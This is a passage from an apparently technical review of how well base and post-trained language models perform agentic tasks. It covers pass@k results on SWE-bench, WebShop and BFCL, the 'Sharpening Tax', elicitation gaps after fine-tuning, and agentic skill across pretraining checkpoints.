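Older base models scored far lower. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks take human professionals. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports METR's tests of models going back to 2019. The 104 longer tasks take people between about one minute and 30 hours. The base model davinci-002, OpenAI's replacement for the original GPT-3, solved none of them. GPT-2's context window was too short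 for the harness, so the researchers assigned it a zero, which they thought reasonable because the far more capable davinci-002 had also scored zero.

To measure such early models at all, Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 single-step tasks that take people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. They estimate that GPT-2 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two seconds.

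davinci-002's score of zero partly reflects the required tool-call format. In one transcript, the harness sent a reminder to put each call between tags named after the tool, but the model wrote `bash > touch test.txt` instead. With a more lenient parser, the harness could have run that command. But the model then imported a timer, waited ten seconds, exited Python and submitted, so this attempt would have failed even with better parsing.

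### Six base models with eight attempts per task

Newer base models did much better in ASAP. Qin and colleagues ran six open ones on three benchmarks, with eight rollouts per task, and tested SWE-bench Verified with both SWE-agent and OpenHands. Each cell below gives pass@1 and then pass@8, in per cent:

| Base model | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | BrowseComp-Plus |
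|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 7.1 / 23.0 | 4.7 / 18.2 | 12.5 / 20.2 | 14.6 / 30.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 / 24.2 | 4.0 / 14.4 | 13.8 / 20.2 | 17.4 / 32.9 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 / 41.4 | 19.7 / 44.8 | 16.0 / 33.7 | 23.3 / 37.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 / 46.6 | 33.0 / 55.4 | 19.8 / 30.3 | 20.5 / 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 / 56.2 | 39.2 / 61.8 | 26.7 / 44.9 | 26.3 / 43.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 / 59.4 | 37.5 / 60.8 | 25.8 / 41.6 | 29.4 / 46.5 |

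Because of ASAP's reference prefixes and hints, these are not rates of unaided success.

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5 lead in all four comparisons. Each wins two, and neither is clearly better than the other. The standard error of a pass@1 score is between one and two percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and three to four on Terminal-Bench, which has only 89 tasks.

A model's generation seems to matter more than its size. Qwen3.5-9B has less than a third as many parameters as the older Qwen3-30B-A3B, yet it scored about three times as high with SWE-agent and eight times as high with OpenHands. Newer models' pretraining data may include more text resembling agents' records, which would explain part of their lead.

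### How much the harness moves one model

With the same weights and the same 500 tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 21.9% of attempts with SWE-agent and 33.0% with OpenHands, a difference far larger than the sampling error. It solved 16 tasks in all eight attempts with SWE-agent and 51 with OpenHands. It trailed Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by 12 points with SWE-agent and by 6 with OpenHands.

The two weakest models did worse with OpenHands, so it isn't the better program for every model. The order of the six models hardly changed between the two programs. The top two swapped places, as did the bottom two, which gives a rank correlation of 0.89. Either program would therefore separate strong base models from weak ones, but neither gives a definitive score for a model.

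The scores of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B vary even more. The same weights have three scores between 20% and 39% on the same benchmark, including the 20.2% that Yu and colleagues measured without a prefix.

### What eight attempts reveal

Repeated attempts show whether a model solves the same tasks reliably or occasionally solves different ones by luck. With SWE-agent, MiMo-V2.5 solved 82 of the 500 tasks in all eight attempts, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 67. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 24.2% of the tasks at least once but none in all eight attempts.

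The benefit of more attempts depends on how a model's successes are spread over the tasks. If p is the chance of solving a particular task in one attempt, and attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − p)^k

Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 24.2% of tasks within eight attempts. It would have solved 46% if it had the same 7.4% chance per attempt on every task, so its successes must be concentrated on a minority of tasks. MiMo-V2.5 solved 59.4%, compared with the 98% expected if its chance were the same on every task. A pass@1 score alone is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do with more attempts.

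### Base models overtaking at many attempts

Oh and colleagues used far more repeated sampling, with 128 rollouts per task, to compare 14 base models with their post-trained versions on BFCL, WebShop and ACEBench. The models have 3 to 35 billion parameters and come from the Gemma-4, Ministral-3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families.

Post-trained models usually score far higher than base models when each gets one attempt at a task. The gap can be extreme on function calling. *PostTrainBench* (2026) reports that base models averaged 1.7% on BFCL tasks even with worked examples, while official instruction-tuned models averaged 85.0%. However, Oh and colleagues found that base models' scores rise more steeply as the number of attempts grows.

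The effect is clearest for Gemma-4-31B on WebShop. The base model succeeds in about 18% of single attempts, compared with about 40% for the post-trained version. The base model overtakes the post-trained version at around three attempts per task, and within 128 attempts it solves 87.6% of the tasks, compared with 56.0%.

Not every base model overtakes. The table below counts the 14 pairs on each benchmark by which model had solved more tasks after 128 attempts. A lead counts as clear if the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero:

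| Benchmark | Base model clearly ahead | No clear difference | Post-trained model clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| WebShop | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| ACEBench | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 11 | 13 |

The result is common on WebShop and ACEBench but rare on BFCL, where Gemma-4-31B is the only base model with a clear lead. BFCL requires longer exchanges of tool calls than most ACEBench tasks, so the base models' advantage may shrink as tool use becomes more demanding.

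Whether a base model catches up with its post-trained version also depends on its size. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the largest base model in each family overtakes its post-trained version at about 22 attempts, while the smallest, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, do not catch up within 128. Post-training seems to give these small models basic skills they lacked, such as writing a well-formed tool call, so they solve more tasks at every number of attempts. Larger base models can already do this some of the time, and post-training mostly changes how often they do.

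### Tasks solved always or never

To see how a model can improve at one attempt and still fall behind at many, Oh and colleagues sorted the tasks by how many of the 128 attempts succeeded. The results for Gemma-4-31B, in per cent of tasks, were:

| Model and benchmark | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, WebShop | 0.0 | 87.6 | 12.4 |
| Post-trained, WebShop | 26.0 | 30.0 | 44.0 |
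| Base, BFCL | 0.0 | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| Post-trained, BFCL | 74.0 | 9.5 | 16.5 |

The base model solves almost every task sometimes but not reliably. After post-training, the model solves most tasks either reliably or never. On 33.0% of WebShop tasks, only the base model ever succeeded, while on 1.4% only the post-trained model did.

"Never" here means not once in 128 attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time would still fail all 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time, so success on some of the apparently lost tasks may have become very unlikely rather than impossible.

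Oh and colleagues explain the shift with the sharpening hypothesis, which holds that post-training mainly makes a model repeat the behaviour it already favoured. The model would then succeed every time on tasks which that behaviour solves, and fail every time on others because it no longer tries the less likely approaches that used to work.

An invented example shows how this makes the curves cross. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt, while a tuned version always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. The base model's score after k attempts is 1 − 0.9^k, or 10%, 19%, 27% and 34% for one to four attempts. The tuned model stays at 30% with more attempts, so the base model overtakes it at the fourth. After 32 attempts, the base model has solved 97% of the tasks.

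The tuned model is still far more dependable. It solves 30% of the tasks four times in a row, while the base model does so for only 0.01%.

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that the base model has an equal chance on every task. If it instead solves a third of the tasks with a probability of 30% per attempt and never solves the others, its pass@1 is still 10%, but it overtakes the tuned model only at the seventh attempt and can never solve more than a third of the tasks.

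### The Sharpening Tax

To express the change in one number, Oh and colleagues define the Sharpening Tax. They first add up how far a model's score at each smaller number of attempts falls short of its score at K attempts:

A(K) = sum of (pass@K − pass@k) for k = 1 to K − 1

They then divide by the share of first attempts that fail and by K − 1, which puts the result between 0 and 1:

S(K) = A(K) / ((K − 1) × (1 − pass@1))

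The tax is the difference between the two models:

Sharpening Tax = S(K) of the base model − S(K) of the post-trained model

A(K) is the average number of failed attempts before a first success, where tasks that the model never solves within K attempts count as zero, as do tasks solved at the first attempt. To see why, let H be the number of the attempt that first solves a randomly chosen task. Each term in the sum, pass@K − pass@k, is the probability that H is greater than k but at most K. A task first solved at attempt H ≤ K therefore counts in H − 1 terms, one for each failure before the success.

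In the example with equal chances, the base model's scores up to K = 4 give A(4) = 0.244 + 0.154 + 0.073 = 0.47. Dividing by 3 × 0.9 gives S(4) = 0.17. The tuned model gains nothing from retries, so its S(4) is 0 and the tax is 0.17.

Despite its name, the tax thus measures how much less a post-trained model's success depends on retries than a base model's does, not how many solvable tasks are lost. If a tuned model solved 99% of tasks every time and the other 1% never, its S(K) would be zero, and it would show a tax relative to any base model that sometimes needs a second attempt to succeed.

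The tax can be positive even when the post-trained model solves more tasks. On BFCL, the post-trained Gemma-4-E4B, the smallest of its family in the study, beat its base model at every number of attempts. It solved 38.5% of the tasks within 128 attempts, compared with 27.0% for the base model, yet the tax was still 0.046. Across all 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark, the tax at 128 attempts was positive in 36, but the base model had clearly solved more tasks in only 18. Comparing the pass@k curves directly is a better way to tell which model solves more tasks.

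A tester can estimate the tax from few rollouts. Values from eight rollouts on half of the tasks had a rank correlation of 0.85 with values from 32 rollouts on the other half. A small test can therefore show whether more attempts are likely to help a base model more than its post-trained version.

### Does the result survive a fairer comparison?

Some post-trained models have a thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of reasoning before they act. Oh and colleagues switched it off, partly because some models lack it and partly because it uses extra computation in each attempt. This limits the post-trained models compared with how people often use them.

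They then tested thinking mode with Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on BFCL. It raised the post-trained models' scores, but the base models still caught up given many attempts, and the tax did not become negative. This evidence is reassuring but narrow, since it covers only two models and one benchmark and leaves out WebShop, where the base models had their largest leads.

The base and post-trained models also ran in different interfaces, each suited to its training. For Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, this difference explains little of the gap between them. Within 32 attempts, the post-trained model solved 52.0% of tasks in its usual interface and 54.4% in the plain-text harness, while the base model solved 78.4% in the plain-text harness.

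Temperature is another possible explanation, because a post-trained model's attempts vary less than a base model's at the same temperature. Oh et al. raised the temperature to 1.3 for the largest post-trained model of each family. This usually improved results at larger numbers of attempts, so the models could still solve some of the lost tasks. However, it never improved pass@1, and it had little effect on Gemma-4-31B.

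A smaller experiment in the same study gives better evidence that training itself causes the loss. Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two puzzle games with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They tested it on 64 new puzzles before and after training, with 128 attempts at each. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box onto a target, pass@1 rose from 20.7% to 46.5% while pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. In FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice, pass@1 rose from 26.3% to 63.7% while pass@128 fell from 89.1% to 74.1%. The starting model was already post-trained, so the experiment does not test a base model, but a change of interface cannot explain the drop in pass@128.

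Post-training can also avoid some of the loss seen in the published models. When Oh and colleagues trained with a higher temperature on puzzles the model kept failing and a lower one on puzzles it had mastered, the Sokoban scores rose to 61.1% with one attempt and 69.7% with 128.

### Are the tasks too easy?

The three benchmarks are fairly simple. A WebShop episode lasts at most 30 actions, most ACEBench tasks involve little interaction, and Oh and colleagues chose benchmarks on which both kinds of model have some success. On tasks that require many correct steps in a row, a base model may succeed so rarely that even 128 attempts would seldom include a success.

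The evidence from software repair is mixed. With SWE-agent, the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B base model solved 56.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks within eight attempts, more than the 49.4% that Qin and colleagues measured for its post-trained version in one attempt. The MiMo-V2.5 base model solved 59.4% within eight attempts, but its post-trained version solved 74.0% in one. Going from four attempts to eight added 5.6 points for the MiMo base model. Even if every further doubling added as much, it would need about 50 attempts to match a single attempt by the post-trained version, and it would probably need more because the gains have been shrinking with each doubling. The post-trained models would also improve with more attempts, so the base models would need even more to catch up, if they could at all.

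### Luck and the need for a checker

A model given 128 attempts at a task may solve it by luck. If an agent that clicked at random had a 1% chance of buying the right product on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in 128 attempts on 72% of the tasks. Oh and colleagues point out that their benchmarks judge the actions taken or the resulting state, not a final answer that could be right despite faulty reasoning. This excludes one kind of luck, but a model can still pick the right action by chance.

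Luck cannot explain the clearest result, in which the Gemma-4-31B base model overtakes its post-trained version on WebShop at about three attempts per task. If each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding by luck, three attempts would solve only about 3% of the tasks. Luck could matter much more for models that overtake after many attempts, or for tasks that a base model solves once in 128 attempts. Running an agent that chooses valid actions at random would show how much of each score could be due to luck.

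The WebShop result also has limited practical value because it depends on recognising the successful attempt. A shopper cannot let an agent buy 128 products in the hope that one is right, because each purchase has consequences and a real shop has no equivalent of the benchmark's checker. Here the post-trained model's higher success rate on the first attempt matters more than the base model's ability to solve more tasks over many attempts.

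## How far do these scores understate what the same weights can do once tuned?

The elicitation gap is the difference between how a model performs on a test and how the same weights could perform with better prompting or tuning. In published comparisons, tuned versions of base models score from 1.1 to 50 times as high as the base models, so no fixed correction converts one score into the other.

Even a single model has no single gap, because the answer depends on how much tuning one allows. For a tuning budget B:

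gap(B) = (best score the same weights can reach with tuning effort B) − (score in the test)

Nobody knows the best score the weights could reach after tuning, so researchers use the score from one particular tuning recipe. This tends to underestimate the gap if both tests give the model the same help, but often they do not.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

In 2024, METR measured how post-training affected GPT-4's performance on agent tasks. A developer, or someone who steals the weights, can improve a model after its safety evaluation, so evaluators need to know how much margin to leave. METR ran the GPT-4 base model and two post-trained releases in the same simple harness, which let the model run Bash and Python commands. The base model's prompt included a demonstration of an agent at work. The 195 tasks included programming puzzles, server repairs and questions the agent could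 research on the web.

The base model scored 5%, give or take 2 points, and the June 2023 release scored 30%, give or take 6. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate harness produced about the same gain.

Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the gap. The researchers spent only a day or two on the base model's prompt and thought better results were likely. They also screened some groups of tasks with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, keeping a group only if that agent had some success, which favours post-trained models.

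On the other hand, even 5% may overstate the base model's ability as an agent. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, made up a fifth of the total weight. If the researchers kept its usual four options per question, an agent that guessed every GPQA answer and failed everything else would also score about 5%.

METR then gave the June 2023 release more tools, better prompts and a reward model that chose among eight candidate actions at each step. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement METR measured therefore came from OpenAI's own post-training, although the researchers expected that there was still substantial room for improvement.

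### What a few hundred examples can do

A small amount of tuning can have a large effect. Yao and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the two smaller PaLM models on 3,000 trajectories generated by ReAct prompting, all of which ended in correct answers. On HotpotQA, each tuned model beat every prompting method with a model roughly eight times its size. The tuned 8-billion-parameter model did so against the 62-billion-parameter model, and the tuned 62-billion-parameter model against the 540-billion-parameter one.

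Tuning on trajectories that included searches worked much better than tuning on answers alone or on reasoning without actions. Yao and colleagues argue that this is because the search trajectories teach a model how to look facts up, while the other examples mostly teach it to memorise facts, some of them false.

*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) tuned models on only 500 trajectories, all successful attempts by GPT-4. On HotpotQA with a Google search tool, Llama-2-7B rose from 14.8% with prompting to 26.2% after tuning, and GPT-3.5 rose from 31.4% to 39.2%. These were chat models, so the results do not measure how much a base model would gain, but they show that tuning can greatly improve agentic scores even after chat training.

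The experiment also shows how much the measured gap depends on the details of tuning and testing:

- The Llama models could not learn the ReAct format from 100 or 200 examples, but 500 were enough. A tester who stopped at 200 would have found no gap.
- The 26.2% for Llama-2-7B came from LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of added weights. Training all the weights on the same examples gave 30.2%.
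- When the search tool returned nothing half the time, GPT-3.5 fell to 20.8% with prompting but only to 33.6% after tuning. The gap grew from 8 points to 13.

### A gap that is mostly not agentic

*PostTrainBench* provides baselines for four small base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Averaged over seven tests, they score 7.5% with no examples and 18.1% with a few examples in the prompt, while their official instruction-tuned versions score 51.1%. The first score is low largely because the models had trouble with the format. On GPQA, they scored 8.5% without examples, although random guessing would give 25%. The runs with examples also dropped the chat template used in the runs without them, and the two changes together closed about a quarter of the gap to the instruction-tuned versions.

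These averages are weak evidence about agents, because only one of the seven tests involves tools. The others cover mathematics (two tests), science, programming, creative writing and health advice. The tool test is a part of BFCL that requires only a single function call, so none of the seven involves a multi-step agentic task. The averages also weight each test in inverse proportion to its gap, so BFCL, which has the largest gap, counts for only about 7% of the total.

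On BFCL, the base models scored 1.5% without examples and 1.7% with them, against 85.0% for the official instruction-tuned versions. These scores come from a benchmark that mainly tests whether AI agents can do post-training themselves, with ten hours on one GPU. Models tuned by Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 75.9% on BFCL, which closes almost 90% of the gap. Another agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, brought Gemma-3-4B to 89%, above the 67% of Google's instruction-tuned version. Ten hours is little time to teach a model to understand requests, so the base models probably lacked the exact call format more than the underlying skill.

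However, the results of such quick tuning vary widely. GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged only 30.8% on BFCL over all its runs, so a single tuning run can badly underestimate what a model could do.

### Software repair before and after tuning

The most relevant comparisons for long tasks come from Qin and colleagues. They compared two base models in ASAP with the developers' own post-trained versions, which ran in the original SWE-agent harness. They also gave four base models the same light SFT, on 70,000 examples, and tested the results with SWE-agent. The pass@1 scores on SWE-bench Verified, in per cent, were:

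| Model | Tuning | Before | After | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | light SFT | 7.1 | 18.7 | 12 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | light SFT | 7.4 | 19.6 | 12 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | light SFT | 21.9 | 24.6 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | light SFT | 34.2 | 37.5 | 3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | full post-training | 34.2 | 49.4 | 15 | 1.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | full post-training | 37.7 | 74.0 | 36 | 2.0 |

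No single ratio or point gain fits all six rows, even though they use the same benchmark. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B appears twice with the same base score, but its ratio depends on who tuned it. The difference between the two full post-training rows may likewise come as much from the developers' recipes as from the base weights. Qin and colleagues call that comparison descriptive because the base and post-trained models ran under different protocols.

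Other tests widen the range. The ratio is 6 for GPT-4 on the tasks that METR used and 50 for the small models on BFCL with examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no ratio because its score started at zero without a prefix, then reached 80.6% after post-training. Oh and colleagues compared eight model pairs, with each model using the interface that suited it. Single-attempt scores on BFCL rose by a factor of 1.9 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14 for Qwen2.5-3B.

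Models with very low base scores show the largest ratios, partly because a small denominator inflates a ratio. But a score near zero also tends to reflect failures to use the interface correctly, which tuning can fix quickly. A model that already scores 34% has fewer of these failures left to fix.

Tuning changes the gaps between models more than their order. The four models given light SFT kept the same order, although the bottom two were nearly tied both before and after. For the eight pairs of Oh and colleagues, the rank correlation between base and post-trained single-attempt scores works out at 0.95 on BFCL, 0.81 on WebShop and 0.83 on ACEBench. These models differ in size by a factor of about ten, so almost any test of general ability would rank them similarly.

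Comparisons between models with similar base scores are much less reliable. The base versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5 were within four points of each other in both software-repair harnesses, but MiMo was 25 points ahead after post-training.

### What the gap consists of

A base model can score below its tuned version because it cannot use the protocol, stops too early or never finishes, succeeds only some of the time, or lacks a skill that tuning adds. These causes need different fixes, and only the last limits what the base weights can do.

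The share due to the protocol is the easiest to measure, because a tester can change the interface without changing the weights. When Oh and colleagues moved eight base models from the chat-style interface to the plain-text harness, the average gap to the post-trained models shrank by 27% on BFCL, 16% on WebShop and not at all on ACEBench. Most of the gap on all three tests must therefore have other causes, although a better interface might close more of it.

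For the other causes, Qin and colleagues counted what the models did in software repair. The figures, in per cent, were:

| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, base | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, base | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made a valid source edit | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Made a valid new edit after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
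| Left an empty patch | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |
| Submitted explicitly | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Changed exactly the files that the reference fix changes | 44.9 | 61.1 | 57.4 | 72.1 |

The empty patches show how much of the gap comes from failing to produce any work. The ratio between the base and post-trained scores splits into two factors:

pass@1 ratio = (ratio of non-empty patches) × (ratio of correct patches among them)

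- Qwen3.5-35B-A3B: 1.44 = 1.12 × 1.28
- MiMo-V2.5: 1.96 = 1.51 × 1.30

The second factor is almost the same for both models, with a patch about 1.3 times as likely to be right after post-training. The two gaps differ because the MiMo base model so often left no patch. If it had left patches as often as its post-trained version, with no change in their accuracy, it would have solved about 57% of its attempts, closing about half of its 36-point gap. The same change would close only 4 points of Qwen's 15-point gap. Both estimates are probably too high, since the missing patches tend to belong to harder tasks.

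Both models explicitly submitted their work much more often after post-training, but this explains little of the gap in scores because ASAP also grades unsubmitted work. If only submitted work had counted, the base models could have scored at most 20.6% and 26.8%. The ratio of post-trained to base scores would then have been at least 2.4 for Qwen and 2.8 for MiMo, instead of 1.4 and 2.0, if the post-trained models submitted all their correct patches.

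The gap between Qwen's base and post-trained models could be entirely due to unreliability, because the base model solved more tasks within eight attempts than the post-trained model did in one. In principle, tuning would only have to make the base model consistently solve the tasks it already solves occasionally.

It cannot account for MiMo's gap so easily. The post-trained model's pass@1 is 74.0%, so it solved at least that share of the tasks at least once, while the base model solved only 59.4% within eight attempts. Of the 500 tasks, the post-trained model therefore solved at least 73 that the base model did not. These tasks need not require a new skill. The base model may solve some of them too rarely to succeed within eight attempts, and it may have failed others because it never started to edit.

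None of the behaviours in the table is new after post-training. Both base models sometimes recovered from a failed test, and the post-trained versions did so about twice as often. Qin and colleagues conclude that several components of the workflow already exist in the base models and that post-training makes them more consistent. This is a fair reading, but counts like these might not reveal a new skill. If a model came to understand better how a bug arises, for example, the counts would show it only indirectly, as more correct patches or a better choice of files.

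### Does tuning reveal ability or create it?

A good enough test of the base model could in principle find everything the tuned model will be able to do, but only if tuning brings out abilities the base model already has and doesn't add new ones.

The small amounts of data involved support the first view, since 500 or 3,000 trajectories, or ten hours of training on one GPU, seem unlikely to teach a model much about the world. Oh and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from comparing published models, where many larger base models solved more tasks than their post-trained versions when both had many attempts. They see their results as support for the "elicitation theory" of Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, who holds that the base model determines most of the final model's potential and that post-training brings it out.

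What a model can do after tuning also depends partly on its earlier training. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), Singhal, Jennings and colleagues gave one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models 100 billion extra tokens of midtraining, mostly on code repositories and records of code changes, with a small share of agents' trajectories. After the same SFT, the model solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 59.7% without the midtraining. When they left out the trajectories, it solved 60.5%.

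Results for the weaker models in the SFT check by Qin and colleagues suggest that tuning can create new abilities. After tuning, Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 31.8% of the tasks within three attempts, while its base version solved only 24.2% within eight. For Gemma4-26B-A4B, the figures were 31.6% and 23.0%. Each model therefore solved at least 38 tasks after tuning that it had not solved before, with fewer attempts. In tests by Oh and colleagues, small base models also did not catch up with their post-trained versions, even after 128 attempts.

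Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested the question directly. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is already post-trained, and tuned it in two ways on the same 200 search problems. One version learned from worked solutions through SFT. The other used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. They then counted how many of 100 test problems in each category a model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt:

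| Type of problem | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| A second search that depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the problems with dependent searches, the agent gained five solvable problems and lost one after reinforcement learning, while after SFT it gained three and lost seven. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can expand what an agent can do when it has to chain its steps, and they attribute the difference from SFT to the agent learning from its own attempts.

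The evidence is suggestive but weak. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of five to one or wider would happen by chance about 22% of the time. Combining both types of search problem gives ten gains and two losses, and a split at least that wide would happen by chance about 4% of the time. A problem that the starting model solves in 1% of attempts has an even chance of going unsolved in all 64, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of the "new" problems. The worked solutions may have put SFT at a disadvantage, because the researchers assembled them from the dataset's annotations rather than from real attempts by an agent.

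Oh and colleagues started from the same model in their puzzle-game experiments and got the opposite result. Reinforcement learning raised single-attempt scores but reduced the share of puzzles the model could solve within 128 attempts. In Sokoban, GRPO, the algorithm Zhai and colleagues also used, cut that share from 76.6% to 55.3%.

Differences in training may explain some of the conflict. Zhai and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from its starting behaviour, while Oh and colleagues did not. The penalty probably helps preserve less common approaches. The tasks also differ, and no experiment has yet varied the penalty and the task separately.

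Part of the disagreement is about what it means to be able to solve a task. Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve with unlimited attempts. A language model sampled without restrictions gives some tiny probability to almost any text, including almost any correct solution. By this definition, nearly every problem is already within the base model's boundary, so tuning could hardly expand it.

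With a realistic number of attempts, the distinction between revealing an ability and creating one becomes a matter of degree. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a base model picks a good action at each step half the time. It completes the task about once in a million attempts, so no practical test would find the ability. If tuning raises the chance of a good action to 95%, the model succeeds in 36% of attempts. Every good action was already common before tuning, but completing the task is, in practice, new. This is consistent with the mechanism that Zhai and colleagues propose. In their analysis, reinforcement learning shifted the model towards strategies it already had, and most of the improvement came from how it used the information it found.

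The argument applies most strongly to long tasks and to heavy reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on many problems and each improvement builds on the last. Such training can also reward a strategy that was extremely rare in the base model, once the model happens to try it. The controlled experiments here are far smaller than leading developers' training runs. Oh and colleagues leave open whether heavier reinforcement learning goes beyond elicitation, and a base model's test score may not be an upper limit on what such training can achieve.

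### When a base model's score is too high

It is tempting to treat a base model's score at least as a floor for what the weights can do. For an unaided model this is correct, apart from sampling error, because a developer can always leave the weights as they are. It is no longer correct when the harness supplies part of the solution. In that case:

score in the test = unaided score + value of the help

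gap = (tuned score − score in the test) + value of the help

On a sample of 100 tasks, a three-step reference prefix raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score by about 9 points and MiMo-V2.5's by about 14. If the whole gain counts as help, the gap to the post-trained version grows from 15 to about 24 points for Qwen and from 36 to about 50 for MiMo. Some of the gain came from showing the format, which is a fair way to elicit what a model can already do, so the right figures probably lie in between. The effect of ASAP's hints on its scores is unknown.

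An assisted base model can outscore a tuned one. With OpenHands and ASAP's aids, the Qwen3.5-9B base model solved 33.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but after the light SFT it solved 24.6% with SWE-agent. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the scores were 39.2% and 37.5%. Some of these differences come from the change of agent program, but the base score was not a floor for the tuned score in either case.

Poor tuning can also leave a model scoring below its base version. In *PostTrainBench*, the models that Claude Opus 4.6 tuned averaged 41.0% on school mathematics and 24.7% on a programming test, while the base models with a few examples in the prompt averaged 45.0% and 31.5%. A base model's score is a floor on the best that tuning could achieve, but a particular tuning run can fall below it.

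### Should testers tune the model first?

METR concluded from the GPT-4 results that evaluators should fine-tune a model for instruction-following and basic agency before testing it. This is sound advice for a safety evaluation, because an evaluator who had relied on the prompted base model would have reported 5% for weights that reached 30% after post-training.

Qin and colleagues object that tuning every checkpoint is expensive and changes the model under test. The cost depends greatly on the recipe. Singhal and colleagues compare their models after a "short" SFT of 33 billion tokens and a full one of 100 billion, both of which use far more data than the few hundred trajectories in *FireAct*.

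The light SFT results show the second objection. The strongest of the four models scored 4.8 times as high as the weakest before tuning, but only twice as high afterwards. The shared examples gave the weaker models skills that the stronger ones already had. This helps a tester estimate how good the finished model could be, but it can hide the differences between two checkpoints that a developer wants to compare.

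Light tuning does not close the gap either. It raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score by 3 points, about a fifth of the gap to the developer's post-trained version. It closed about half of the gap that remains after subtracting the 9 points that the reference prefix was worth. A safety evaluator would still have to add a margin for better tuning later.

The amount of tuning can also change how two models compare. Singhal and colleagues found that midtraining raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 0.8 points after the short SFT and by 3.8 after the full one. Midtraining without agents' trajectories lowered the score by 1.0 point after the short SFT but raised it by 0.8 after the full one. Differences this small may be noise, but they show that a short tuning run is not enough to choose between two closely matched models.

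A developer who needs scores from before and after tuning can test every checkpoint directly and tune only a few, using the same recipe each time. Comparing the two scores for those few gives an estimate of the gap for that model, harness and recipe. This estimate is more reliable than a ratio borrowed from another model, although the gap may shrink during pretraining as the base model learns to handle the interface without tuning.

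## Which measurements follow agentic skill through a pretraining run?

Running checkpoints as agents gives the most detailed picture of how agentic skill changes during pretraining, but it takes far more computation than the three alternatives: questions taken from agents' trajectories, forecasts from ordinary benchmarks, and the probability a checkpoint assigns to good code or to recorded trajectories. All three can miss changes that an agent run would show. But in an agent run, a checkpoint can appear to be a better agent when it has only become better at using the format.

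### Nine checkpoints of one model

Qin and colleagues used ASAP on nine checkpoints from a pretraining run of their own. The model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Every checkpoint attempted each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times, starting from the same reference prefixes. The run had five stages. Qin and colleagues tested the checkpoint at the end of each stage and, in the first four, also the one two thirds of the way through. The last two columns show how many points each kind of score gained over the final third of a stage:

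| Stage | Training data | Context length in tokens | Gain in ASAP pass@1 | Gain in conventional benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General text | 8,000 | 2.23 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Higher-quality mixture with question-and-answer and instruction data | 8,000 | 0.73 | 2.31 |
| 3 | First trajectory data | 32,000 | 4.35 | 0.09 |
| 4 | More trajectory data | 128,000 | 1.10 | −0.13 |
| 5 | More trajectory data | 256,000 | no midpoint | no midpoint |

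Pass@1 was 10.2% at the end of stage 2, 23.0% two thirds of the way through stage 3, and 27.3% at the end of stage 3. It then rose to 30.0% after stage 4 and 30.7% after stage 5. Stage 3 therefore accounted for 17 of the final 31 points.

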